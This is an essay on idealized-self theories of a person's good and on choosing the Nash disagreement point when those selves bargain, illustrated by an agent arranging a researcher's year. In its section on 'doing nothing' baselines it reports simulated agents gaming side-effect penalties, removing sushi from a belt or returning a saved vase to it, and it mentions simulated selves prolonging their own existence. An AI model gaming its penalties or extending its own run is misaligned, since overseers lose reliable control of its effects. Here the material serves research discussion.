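# Choosing the disagreement point when one person's idealized selves bargain

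## How one person can have several idealized selves

In moral philosophy, to idealize a person's values is to ask what that person would want if they knew more, thought more clearly, and had reflected longer. Some philosophers use the answer to define what is good for the person, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed it as the aim for a very capable machine. Both uses face the problem that a person can be idealized in several defensible ways, and the resulting versions of the person may want different things. One proposal is to treat these versions as parties to a negotiation and act on the bargain they would strike. But the terms of a bargain depend on what each party gets if the negotiation fails, and it is far from obvious what that would be for versions of a single person.

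### Ideal-advisor theories

The case for idealizing starts from desires that rest on mistakes. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines being thirsty and wanting to drink from a glass, then no longer wanting to after learning that it holds poison. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the marriage would fail. If getting what you want can leave you no better off, perhaps your good is what you would want if you knew the facts.

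That simple version fails when a desire depends on lacking information. Someone who wants to see a film has reason to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of the same person already knows them and so does not want to look. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives this example; CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposed aim for advanced AI. Asking the informed version for advice avoids the problem. Peter Railton's 1986 formula identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of thought or means-end reasoning. An extrapolation is a model of what a person would want after some specified improvement, and an idealized self is the holder of the preferences that one extrapolation yields.

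Railton's predecessors did not all specify the same improvement. Henry Sidgwick (1874) required the person to foresee the consequences of every available action. John Rawls (1971) required careful reflection on what it would be like to carry out a whole plan of life. John Harsanyi (1982) required the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind conducive to rational choice. A person in a bad temper could meet Sidgwick's condition but fail Harsanyi's, and the two conditions may produce different wishes.

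The label "Ideal Advisor" comes from Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which rejects these theories. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, sets out two of Rosati's objections. The first is that your advisor may not care about what you care about. The advisor needs empathy to grasp how much a tactless person hurts her friends, but if the tactless person has none, the advisor's wishes may move her no more than the cravings of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would move someone who hates chocolate. The second is that a single advisor may be impossible. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of close sympathy with others and a life of resolute obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress, and each life takes a certain sort of person to appreciate fully. An advisor who could appreciate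 both would be so changeable that she would have no personality left with which to prefer one.

Norlin thinks this raises a puzzle but doesn't prove an impossibility. He adds that Rosati might accept a more modest account, in which the advisor knows everything the person is capable of knowing. That seems right, but what a person is capable of knowing depends on who she has already become, so the modest account may give her several possible advisors in place of a single impossible one.

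### Why the improvement does not fix one answer

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. His "too many voices" objection, as Muehlhauser and Williamson report it, is the most relevant here. A person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so the same person given full information at twenty and at sixty would become two different advisors, who may well disagree.

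The order of experiences also matters if Sobel is right that nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and that living one can make a person a worse judge of the next. He considered having the advisor forget each life before living the next, then recover all the memories at the end, but he doubted that this would work. Suddenly remembering a life from a foreign outlook is different from living it, and the procedure might drive the advisor mad. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's deeper worry that the limitations full information removes do much to shape our capacity to value anything.

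A person's idealized selves can also differ in the kind of reflection that produces them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge of facts, consideration of more arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some increase in self-control. Greater self-control raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others. The entry also suggests asking what a person with circular pizza preferences would want after learning about preference reversals, and it allows that the answer could vary wildly with how one explains them.

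A surgeon is wondering whether to leave her practice for a religious order. One idealized version of her reads everything that bears on the choice and argues it through with the best critics on each side, then lives with the order for two years. Another lives with the order for two years first, then does the same reading and arguing. The first might well want her to keep operating and the second want her to join, even if neither has made an error the other could point out.

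A defender of ideal advisors could deny that one person's advisors would disagree, or could privilege one of them. Muehlhauser and Williamson find both replies weak. The claim that all the advisors would agree needs a substantive defence, and privileging the self at one particular moment looks ad hoc. The remaining option is to combine the advisors' views, which requires deciding how much of what the reader wants is worth how much of what the novice wants. Rosati notes that the philosopher Allan Gibbard defends an old view, which he finds in Sidgwick, that comparing utilities is as much a problem within one person as between people.

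The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs Sobel's argument premise by premise and finds that it depends on requiring the advisor never to err. Without that requirement, an advisor may work from incomplete information or even contradict itself occasionally. This does seem to ease the worries about amnesia and madness. It helps the surgeon much less, because tolerating error does not tell her which of two equally careful advisors to follow. A commenter on the same essay, torekp, suggests instead that when some informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. That could be true, but the surgeon would still have to decide what to do.

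### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a procedure by which the discordant voices can reach a decision. They start from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Personal CEV applies the same idea to one person. To find it, they suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would form a parliament, voting on the choices to be made and trading with one another, and the outcome would be taken as the person's extrapolated volition. The procedure is modeled on a parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people unsure which moral theory is true, in which each theory has influence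 in proportion to its probability.

Members of the parliament don't need amnesia, because each lives only one life. Different members can also have the sensibilities that Rosati considers incompatible, whereas a single advisor would need them all. But no member can compare its own life with every other, so members may misjudge what they have or lack. Sobel also feared that an advisor used to perfection would think its limited original better off dead, and Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that a parliament of such advisors might think so too. They also worry that choosing members at random would produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane.

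The model's two defenders say its aim is modest. Railton was trying to define a person's good, and a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is meant to find out what is good for someone, accurately enough for practical purposes. Its defenders think they would know more about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted.

A commenter on the article raised an objection that this defence does not fully meet. Nobody accepts a parliament of human beings as the final answer to how one person's welfare compares with another's, so the commenter asked why we should accept one for comparisons within a person. One reply is that the parliament only has to be informative, not final. But that reply needs some reason to think that votes and trades track what is good for the surgeon, and Muehlhauser and Williamson offer little beyond their own willingness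 to listen. Another reply is that less is at stake within a person, because an outvoted minority of citizens has to live with the result, whereas the reader and the novice have no lives of their own to lose. That makes a rough procedure easier to tolerate inside one person, but it also removes a common reason for bargaining, which is that each party has a claim to fair treatment. Anyone who wants the selves to bargain therefore needs to explain why an idealized self has any claim on the outcome.

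Another comment raised the concern that the members might not serve the person they came from. They might debate for as long as possible to prolong their own existence, or push for whichever life would turn her into a copy of themselves. This problem can be solved by stipulating that the parties to the bargain have preferences only about the actual person's life, which rules out a wish to keep the simulation running.

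### Uncertainty about the selves and conflict between them

Whether the selves have a claim depends on why they disagree. Yudkowsky has two terms that roughly fit here, though he calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them. Spread covers cases where a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, intractable or random, as when the best available forecast is a 30% chance that she will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle covers cases where her volition contradicts itself, as when she would not want the banana if she were given it but would complain indignantly if she were denied it.

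The surgeon's problem fits neither term neatly. A good enough model might predict the reader and the novice exactly, and each might be consistent, but they still disagree with each other. Spread can hide this kind of disagreement because Yudkowsky counts quantum randomness, as well as ignorance, among its sources. His example is Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could specify the code of an AI. Fred's counterparts in different branches of quantum history would probably write different code, and no further evidence about Fred would reveal which counterpart is correct.

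A 2005 argument by David Enoch, quoted in a comment under *Against utilitarianism*, helps to distinguish disagreements where one idealized self is mistaken from those where neither is. You check the batteries in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't be a defect. Enoch uses this against people who idealize desires while holding that desires create value, since on their view there seems to be nothing for the improved desires to get right. If extrapolations track an independent fact about the surgeon's good, then at least one of the reader and the novice is wrong, as when two watches show different times. If extrapolations determine what her good is, both may be correct, and the conflict is within her values.

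If exactly one extrapolation is right and she does not know which, the usual approach is to give each a probability, look for evidence, and choose the option with the highest expected value. A mistaken self has no claim to compensation, and she can drop it once she identifies it. If both selves are legitimate, no evidence will eliminate either, and there is no fact about which one is right to which she could assign probabilities. She could still add up the selves' utilities, but only after putting them on a common scale, which Gibbard's problem makes hard. Bargaining does not require a common scale. The standard solution, due to John Nash, uses how strongly each self prefers some options to others by its own standards, a weight for each self, and a description of what happens without a deal. Bargaining is therefore a more natural response to conflict between legitimate selves than to uncertainty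 about which self is right.

The line between being uncertain which idealized self is right and having several equally good ones is not perfectly sharp. Bostrom designed his parliament for uncertainty, where moral theories also lack a common scale, and the bargain stands in for an expected value that nobody knows how to compute. Muehlhauser and Williamson's position is slightly awkward because they defend the parliament as a way of finding something out. That suits uncertainty, but the voices that worried Sobel may all be equally good.

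### Where the weights come from

Even if every self in a parliament is legitimate, someone has to decide how much each one counts. Giving each self one vote is the simplest method and probably the least reliable. Suppose the surgeon's modeller splits the reader into three selves, according to whether she began with philosophy, history or medicine, but keeps the novice as one. If the three readers want the same thing, their side goes from one vote in two to three in four, even though nothing about the surgeon has changed.

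When it is uncertain which idealized self is the right one, each can be weighted by its probability of being right, but this doesn't work if every self is legitimate. Yudkowsky suggests weighting by something closer to quality. In his scheme for humankind, a minor, muddled preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He also considers distance, which is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Applied to one person, this would give more weight to selves that are consistent and whose reasons she could follow. Strength of preference needs care, because a self's utilities already reflect how much more it cares about one issue than another, and including that in its weight would count it twice. Yudkowsky also wants distance and spread to weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that", which a single weight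 cannot express.

The surgeon herself might set the weights. Yudkowsky's formula includes the condition that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so a person has some say over which of her desires go in. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, he describes a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks it an excellent idea, and he does not want that craving counted as a reason to supply the drug. In plain cases of capture like this, the actual person's refusal seems good enough. It is less clear for the reader and the novice. If the surgeon of today sets their weights, she decides which improvements count using the very judgment that idealization was meant to improve. Her idealized selves could set the weights instead, but the reader and the novice will each have a view about that too. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith lists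 circularity of this general kind, along with indeterminacy, among his doubts about the whole approach. Equal weights are a fair default for selves that differ substantially, as long as they are treated as an assumption and not a finding, and a bargain that collapses when the weights shift slightly deserves less trust.

### If the members do not agree

Yudkowsky's answer to disagreement was that an AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated volition, and should keep acceptable options open where the extrapolation might settle in several places. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his remark. Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament is more ambitious, since its members trade to reach a decision despite their differences. Muehlhauser and Williamson do not say what happens if no trade goes through.

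That omission affects the trades, because a member who weighs an offer has to compare it with what happens if there is no deal. If two people haggling over a house fail to agree, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps the money. The reader and the novice are selves of the same surgeon, so they own nothing separately and cannot walk away from each other. If they fail to agree, she might carry on at the hospital as before, a lottery might give the decision to one of them, or both might face the outcome they like least. The novice will accept different terms in each case, so someone has to specify which one applies.

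## What the disagreement point does in a bargain

In an example from *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Bill has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash gives every item a value to each man and works out which swap two rational people should expect to make. Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. The value of Bill's belongings to him rises from 12 to 24, and the value of Jack's to him rises from 6 to 11.

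A bargaining problem, in Nash's sense, consists of the outcomes the parties could agree on and the outcome if they don't agree. Each outcome is a list of utilities, one for each party. The list for no agreement is the disagreement point, or fallback. For Bill and Jack it is (12, 6), which needs no argument because without a deal they would each keep what they own. One person's idealized selves have no fallback this obvious, and different choices of fallback can lead to very different bargains.

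### Nash's solution and its axioms

The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Bill gains 12 from the swap and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Jack kept his toy, Bill would gain 8 and Jack 6, and the product would be 48.

Nash derived the rule of multiplying gains from conditions that look much less arbitrary than the rule itself. He starts from utilities that represent how someone chooses between lotteries. Suppose a person is indifferent between a holiday and a lottery with an 80% chance of the best outcome on offer and a 20% chance of the worst. On a scale from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, the holiday has a utility of 80. The choice of 0 and 100 is a convention, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so Nash requires that the solution stay the same when a party's utility is measured from a different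 zero or in different units.

The other axioms are about the bargain itself. Efficiency rules out any outcome if another would leave both parties better off. Symmetry requires equal gains when the possible gains look the same from either side. Nash used this axiom to express equal bargaining skill. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome they settle on. Nash also assumes that the parties can use lotteries and that some outcome would benefit them both.

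The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains, using units in which each party gains 1 from it. No feasible outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it with the first outcome would give a lottery with a product above 1. The feasible outcomes therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were feasible, efficiency and symmetry would require a gain of 1 each. That outcome is also in the smaller set of outcomes that are actually feasible, so independence requires the same choice there.

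Critics have found the independence axiom easiest to doubt. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a change in the most a party could hope for may change its aspirations, and therefore the bargain. Other solutions, such as Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's, replace independence with a different axiom.

Equal bargaining skill has no obvious counterpart among idealized selves, and some selves may deserve more influence than others. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, a draft of a paper that came out in 2024, face the same difficulty with a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In their model the theories take the place of the parties. Each theory has its own utility scale, and its weight is the person's credence in it. The model also needs a set of options, including lotteries, and a disagreement point. The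 theories then settle on the option with the largest weighted product of gains. With idealized selves in place of theories, and with weights wA and wB that add up to 1, two selves A and B would maximize

(uA − dA)^wA × (uB − dB)^wB

where u is a self's utility from an option and d is its utility at the disagreement point.

This weighting also keeps the bargain the same when a modeller splits the surgeon's reader into three selves who want the same thing, as long as the three share the reader's original weight. Their exponents then add up to the reader's original exponent.

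### Ana and her two selves

Ana is a researcher with a family, and an agent makes arrangements for her. She has two idealized selves, equally well informed and equally weighted. Self A values research days and self B values family days. The agent can arrange a year of research, a year with the family, or a project that her family can take part in. It can also choose among these by lottery.

| Outcome | Self A | Self B |
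|---|---|---|
| a: research | 100 | 0 |
| b: family | 0 | 100 |
| c: joint project | 80 | 60 |
| Status quo | 60 | 10 |
| Inaction | 20 | 50 |

Self A is indifferent between the joint project and a lottery with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of b. Self B is indifferent between the joint project and a lottery with a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of a. The table does not imply that 80 units for self A are more than 60 units for self B.

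The last two rows are possible fallbacks. Ana now spends most of her spare days on research, and keeping things as they are gives (60, 10). But her commitments need renewing. If the agent did nothing, they would lapse and she would be at home much more, which gives (20, 50).

### Excluding outcomes and setting the terms

If we leave out the joint project for now, a lottery with an x% chance of a has utilities (x, 100 − x), so the two selves are in effect dividing 100 units.

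As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, an outcome is a candidate only if it leaves no party below the disagreement point. With the status quo as the fallback, self A must get at least 60 and self B at least 10, so the chance of a must be between 60% and 90%. With inaction as the fallback, self A must get at least 20 and self B at least 50, so the chance of a must be between 20% and 50%. These ranges don't overlap, so no lottery is acceptable to both of Ana's selves under both fallbacks.

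The fallback also affects who gets the better terms among the lotteries that remain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger bargaining position. Suppose the status quo is the fallback and someone proposes (65, 35). Self A would gain 5 and self B would gain 25, so the product of their gains is 125. Moving one unit from B to A raises A's gain by a fifth and lowers B's by only a twenty-fifth, so the product rises to 144.

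The same thing happens if the selves make rival demands. Self A holds out for (80, 20) and self B for (65, 35). Each stands to gain 15 units by holding out if the other concedes. If neither concedes, self A loses the 5 units it would have gained by conceding, and self B loses 10. Self B has more to lose, so it has more reason to concede. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989) describes John Harsanyi's version of a model by Frederik Zeuthen, in which the demand with the larger product of gains prevails. Here that is self A's demand, with a product of 200 against 125 for self B's. The economist Rasmusen uses a similar pressure to explain why people often split things evenly, since whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough.

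Each self gets its fallback plus half of what remains of the 100 units after both fallbacks are met. If R units remain and self A takes x of them, self B takes R − x, and the product of their gains, x(R − x), is largest when x is half of R. When the status quo is the disagreement point, the fallbacks total 70 units and leave 30, so each self gains 15 and the bargain is (75, 25). When inaction is the disagreement point, the fallbacks also total 70 units, but the bargain is (35, 65). Nash reaches the same rule, that both make the same profit, for people who can pay each other in money and whose utility is roughly linear in it.

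Self A's result also equals 50 + (dA − dB)/2. Raising self A's fallback by ten units therefore raises self A's result by five and lowers self B's by five. If failure becomes worse for both selves by the same amount, the result doesn't change. Ana's two fallbacks are equally wasteful, so the difference between a 75% and a 35% chance of a year of research comes entirely from which self would suffer more without a deal.

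Ana's selves gain equally only on the scales chosen for their utilities. Doubling self A's scale would make a year of research count as 200 and the status quo as (120, 10). Every product of gains would double, so the same lottery would still have the largest one. Its utilities would be (150, 25), with a gain of 30 for self A and 15 for self B, but Ana would still have a 75% chance of a. Adding a constant to all of self A's utilities, including its fallback, wouldn't change the lottery either, because the gains would be the same. Under any such rescaling, each self still gets half of the largest gain it could have without pushing the other below its fallback, so bargaining doesn't need a common scale.

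With unequal weights, each self gets its fallback plus a share of the remainder proportional to its weight, as long as a feasible lottery provides that much. If self A had three quarters of the weight, the status quo bargain would move from (75, 25) to (82.5, 17.5).

A fallback that is much worse for one self than for the other can override the weights, though. Suppose self B has only a tenth of the weight, and failure would be a catastrophe for self A but no worse than a year of research for self B, which puts the disagreement point at (−1000, 0). The remainder is then 1,100 units, and self B's tenth is 110. No lottery gives self B more than 100, so the Nash solution is b for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this to happen. Their concern is fanaticism, where a theory that someone gives hardly any credence decides what that person does. They judge that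 bargaining resists fanaticism better than maximizing expected value does, but isn't immune to it.

### What the joint project adds

The Pareto frontier (the outcomes where no self can gain without another losing) was a straight line between a and b. With the joint project, it bends at c. From a to c, self B gains three units for each unit self A gives up, but from c to b, B gains only half a unit for each. The rule of half the remainder no longer applies directly, and finding the largest product means checking both segments. The joint project is better for both selves than either fallback, so neither fallback excludes it.

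Good compromises like this make the exact weights less important, which helps a person who is unsure how to weight her selves. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two theories that rate three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with a fallback of (0, 0). The Nash solution is the middle option whenever the first theory's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Without the middle option, any shift in the weights would shift the outcome by an equal amount.

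Some compromises are available only when several decisions go into one bargain. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1m either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters much more, and a commonsense theory, on which the killing matters much more. If she takes the decisions one at a time, with each theory's worst result as the fallback, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she kills nobody and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. That combination scores 9 on both theories, and each theory's favourite scores 10.

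Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious weakness. No one can bargain over a whole life at once, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. It is partly why they tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one way of maximizing expected value. Ana's agent would face the same difficulty, because a bargain over each weekend could have a different result from a bargain over the year.

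### Is "no agreement" a fact or a choice?

Bill and Jack's disagreement point is a matter of fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think that talk of bargaining between moral theories is "only metaphorical", and they see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. In their view, the task is to pick a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory verdicts.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several reasonably natural candidates for the disagreement point but don't find any of them uniquely compelling. One is the worst case, in which each theory is assigned its lowest utility, either among all the available options or only among those on the Pareto frontier. Another is random dictatorship, the expected result of a lottery in which each theory's favourite option is chosen with probability equal to the theory's weight. The disagreement point could also be defined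 without using the theories' utilities, for example as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Ana's status quo would belong in this last group.

If Ana's agent adjusts the fallback until the answer looks right, she learns only what the agent already thought, not what her idealized selves would settle on. But the agent can also judge a fallback's verdicts by more general principles. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue, for instance, that an option should not affect the choice among the others if every theory ranks it below one of them. This gives them a reason to measure the worst case over the Pareto frontier and ignore the options below it. Someone could accept this principle without any opinion about whether Ana should spend the year on research.

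A defender of the factual view can reply that Ana's agent is real, even if the selves are hypothetical. The agent will either act or do nothing, and if it does nothing, her commitments will lapse. It could find out what would follow without consulting either self. If the bargain is meant to give the agent instructions, a failure to agree leaves it without any, and an agent without instructions might be expected to do nothing.

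But an agent without instructions could just as well carry on as before, renewing each commitment as it came up. Whether a deadlock leads to (20, 50) or (60, 10) depends on how someone has set up the agent. If anyone built Muehlhauser and Williamson's parliament, they would likewise have to decide what the software returns when no trade goes through, and only that choice would determine what happens without agreement.

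Real bargains can also have more than one candidate for the disagreement point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, study two models in which people take turns making offers. The parties want to settle because they are impatient in one model, and because the negotiations might break down in the other. As these incentives become very small, the outcome in each model approaches the Nash solution, but only "with the proper disagreement point chosen". Binmore and colleagues explain how to choose it in their 1989 survey. If delay is what pushes the parties to settle, the disagreement point is what they would get from talking forever. If the risk of breakdown matters much more than delay, it is what they would get after a breakdown. When both matter, it can fall somewhere in between.

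The survey also considers a party that can walk out and take the best offer available elsewhere. Suppose a union and a firm are dividing 100 units. They are equally patient, neither gets anything during a strike, and the workers could leave for other jobs worth 40. Economists who model wage negotiations often use the other jobs as the disagreement point. The workers then get 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70. According to Binmore and colleagues, the strike is the correct disagreement point when the parties settle to avoid delay. The workers then get 50, and the other jobs make no difference because they are worth less than that. If the other jobs were worth 60, the workers would get exactly 60. However, the result may no longer be unique if a party can walk out immediately after the other refuses an offer.

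Suppose Ana's commitments come up for renewal at the end of the month. While her selves negotiate, her life stays at (60, 10). If they haven't agreed when the month ends, her commitments lapse and she ends up at (20, 50). The status quo therefore resembles an impasse, and inaction resembles a breakdown. Following Binmore and colleagues, one would choose between the status quo and inaction by asking whether the selves settle to avoid delay or to avoid the risk of breakdown. But simulated selves might finish negotiating very quickly, so they have no reason to be impatient or to fear a deadline unless whoever runs the simulation gives them one.

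In Nash's 1953 model, which the same survey describes, each party first commits to what it will do if the negotiations fail, and the two threats together fix the disagreement point. This works for people who can act separately, but Ana's selves can't set their fallback this way. Self A can't make Ana go to the laboratory while self B makes her stay at home, so neither has a threat of its own to carry out.

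Ana's selves are more like the two roommates in Vartiainen's *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (2007), who share the only available apartment in town and are trying to agree on rules about cleaning, cooking, music and guests. If they fail, they will still live together and some pattern of behaviour will emerge, but the description of their problem doesn't determine which one. Vartiainen complains that writers on arbitration, who treat a bargain as a fair arbitrator's decision, typically don't explain why the disagreement point they choose would come about without an agreement.

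Whether that complaint applies to Ana depends on what her bargain is for. Binmore and colleagues want to predict what rational people will agree to, and they say their theory has only peripheral relevance to what is just or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. For a prediction, the fallback has to be what the parties really expect, or it won't affect what they accept. But Ana's agent needs a defensible way to combine what self A and self B want, not a prediction of how they would haggle. For that purpose, the fallback can serve as a baseline for measuring gains even if it would never come about. This makes Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's view that the fallback is a choice more plausible for idealized selves.

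Facts about what would have happened without the agent still matter when choosing the disagreement point. If Ana would have spent 60 units' worth of her year on research without the agent's help, and the agent's bargain gives self A only 50, then self A has a complaint. Showing that the bargain was fair relative to a baseline that would never have happened does little to answer it.

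## Status quo and inaction as the fallback

Under the status quo fallback, Ana's present life continues, whatever effort that requires, while under the inaction fallback her agent does nothing, so her research commitments lapse.

The world can also improve without the agent. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a toy world whose state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, where one cell is best for people. The world starts fairly near that cell because people have been improving it, and at each step without an AI agent they have an 80% chance of moving it one cell closer. Freezing the world at its starting position is worth about 4.1, on a scale where a position unrelated to anyone's wishes is worth 0. Letting people continue without the agent is worth about 7.8. A bargain that measured gains from the frozen position would count the extra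 3.7 units as a benefit of agreement, although people would have had them anyway.

### Ana's bargain from each starting point

With the status quo at (60, 10), the Nash bargaining solution is c, the joint project, at (80, 60). Self A gains 20 and self B gains 50, so the product of their gains is 1,000. Mixing in a little of a or b lowers this product. With b, each unit self A loses, 5% of its gain, gives self B only half a unit, 1% of its gain. With a, each unit self A gains, 5% of its gain, takes three units from self B, 6% of its gain. Larger moves away from c lower the product further.

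With inaction at (20, 50), the joint project (c) would give self A a gain of 60 and self B a gain of only 10, for a product of 600. Moving towards b now raises the product, because each move takes one unit from A, a sixtieth of its gain, and gives B half a unit, a twentieth of its gain. The product peaks at 800 at (60, 70), where the gains are 40 and 20 and a further move would lower A's gain and raise B's by the same 2.5%. The agent can reach this point with a lottery that gives Ana a 75% chance of the joint project and a 25% chance of a year with her family (b).

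| Fallback | Bargain without the joint project | Bargain with it |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo (60, 10) | (75, 25) | (80, 60) |
| Inaction (20, 50) | (35, 65) | (60, 70) |

The choice of fallback matters less when a good compromise is available. If the fallback switches from the status quo to inaction, self A loses 40 units without the joint project and 20 with it. Because the frontier bends at c, some errors in measuring the fallback also don't change the bargain. With self B's value for the present held at 10, the status quo bargain would be c for any value to self A from 0 to about 63.

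The inaction bargain leaves self A with the 60 units it has now and raises self B from 10 to 70, so self B gets all the improvement over Ana's present life. Whether self A can complain depends on whether it has any claim to what Ana happens to be doing now.

### What counts as doing nothing

"The agent does nothing" could mean that it doesn't act now, that it has never acted, or that it never existed. Researchers trying to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects had to distinguish these meanings because their simulated agents behaved differently under each one.

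In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) rewarded an agent for its task and penalized it for moving the world away from a baseline. The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. They tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so it moves the world away from its starting state. Under two of the three penalties they tried, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it, although its task did not require this.

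Comparing the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it creates another when the agent is rewarded for saving a vase on the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. As a result, the agent usually collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

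Alexander Turner and colleagues had proposed a stepwise baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues found that a version of it avoided both kinds of bad behaviour. Its weakness is that it includes the effects of whatever the agent has already done. Krakovna, writing under her forum name, Vika (2020), gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open, so the agent has no reason to close it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a version in which the wind then blows in and knocks over a vase. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

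Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, used a different comparison, with a world in which the AI never turned on. They imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and compare what one would expect in each case. Vika treats an agent that does nothing as much like one that was never deployed. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings.

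That difference matters a great deal for Ana. If the agent started this morning, not acting now and never having acted both lead to (20, 50). After three years, they lead to different outcomes. If the agent merely doesn't act now, the bookings it made last month still stand, and the fallback is close to her present life. If it had sat idle for three years, she might have no laboratory to go back to, because she has stopped doing the things she relies on it to do. An idle agent can therefore be worse for her than no agent. If it had never existed, she would have kept her own calendar and probably renewed most of the commitments herself, so the fallback may be nearer to (60, 10) than to (20, 50).

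Of the three meanings, the agent never having existed seems the most relevant to whether it has made Ana worse off, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably just try again. Small differences also grow. In their example, an AI decides a close election by giving a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. They therefore compare what one could have predicted beforehand, which suits bargaining because a fallback is an expected utility and unpredictable differences tend to average out. But an Ana who had lived without the agent for ten years might have a different career and other children, and it isn't clear why that life should be the fallback for the actual Ana.

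Work since 2025 still uses several of these baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline, partly because it doesn't penalize a single action more than once. Marklund and colleagues instead compare having an agent with having no agent at all. In their model, the world without an agent changes according to its own rule, which is separate from what an idle agent would cause.

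They also point out that the side-effects literature uses a baseline to measure and limit an agent's impact, whereas they use one to judge how good the result is. A bargain is closer to their use, because its baseline decides how much of each self's utility counts as a gain. Nobody penalizes Ana's agent for leaving the disagreement point, so it has no reason to put a vase back on the belt. In a comment under her post, Vika explains that a baseline indicates what happens by default, not what should happen. That is enough for filtering out effects the agent didn't cause. But a bargain uses the default to settle which self gets better terms, so someone has to defend the choice of default.

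### The case for Ana's present life

The best argument for the status quo fallback is that Ana is a real person who will live with the outcome of the bargain, while her idealized selves are only models. With any other fallback, an agent could leave her with less of something she values than she has today and justify the loss as fair to one of those models. The status quo fallback guards against this by in effect giving each self a veto.

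Ana's present life is also evidence of what she wants. Lindner and colleagues, following Rohin Shah and co-workers, observe that people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so you can see much of what they care about in what they have left alone. Ana may have kept Thursday evenings free for years without telling anyone why, and a model of her values could easily miss it.

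But people also come to fit circumstances they didn't choose. Marklund and colleagues mention that people want oxygen and the Earth has plenty of it, although nobody set the level. Humans evolved to suit the air. Individuals can adapt in a similar way during their lives. If Ana has stopped missing her friends because she never sees them, her contentment gives the agent better evidence of how she has adapted than of what she would want with a freer choice.

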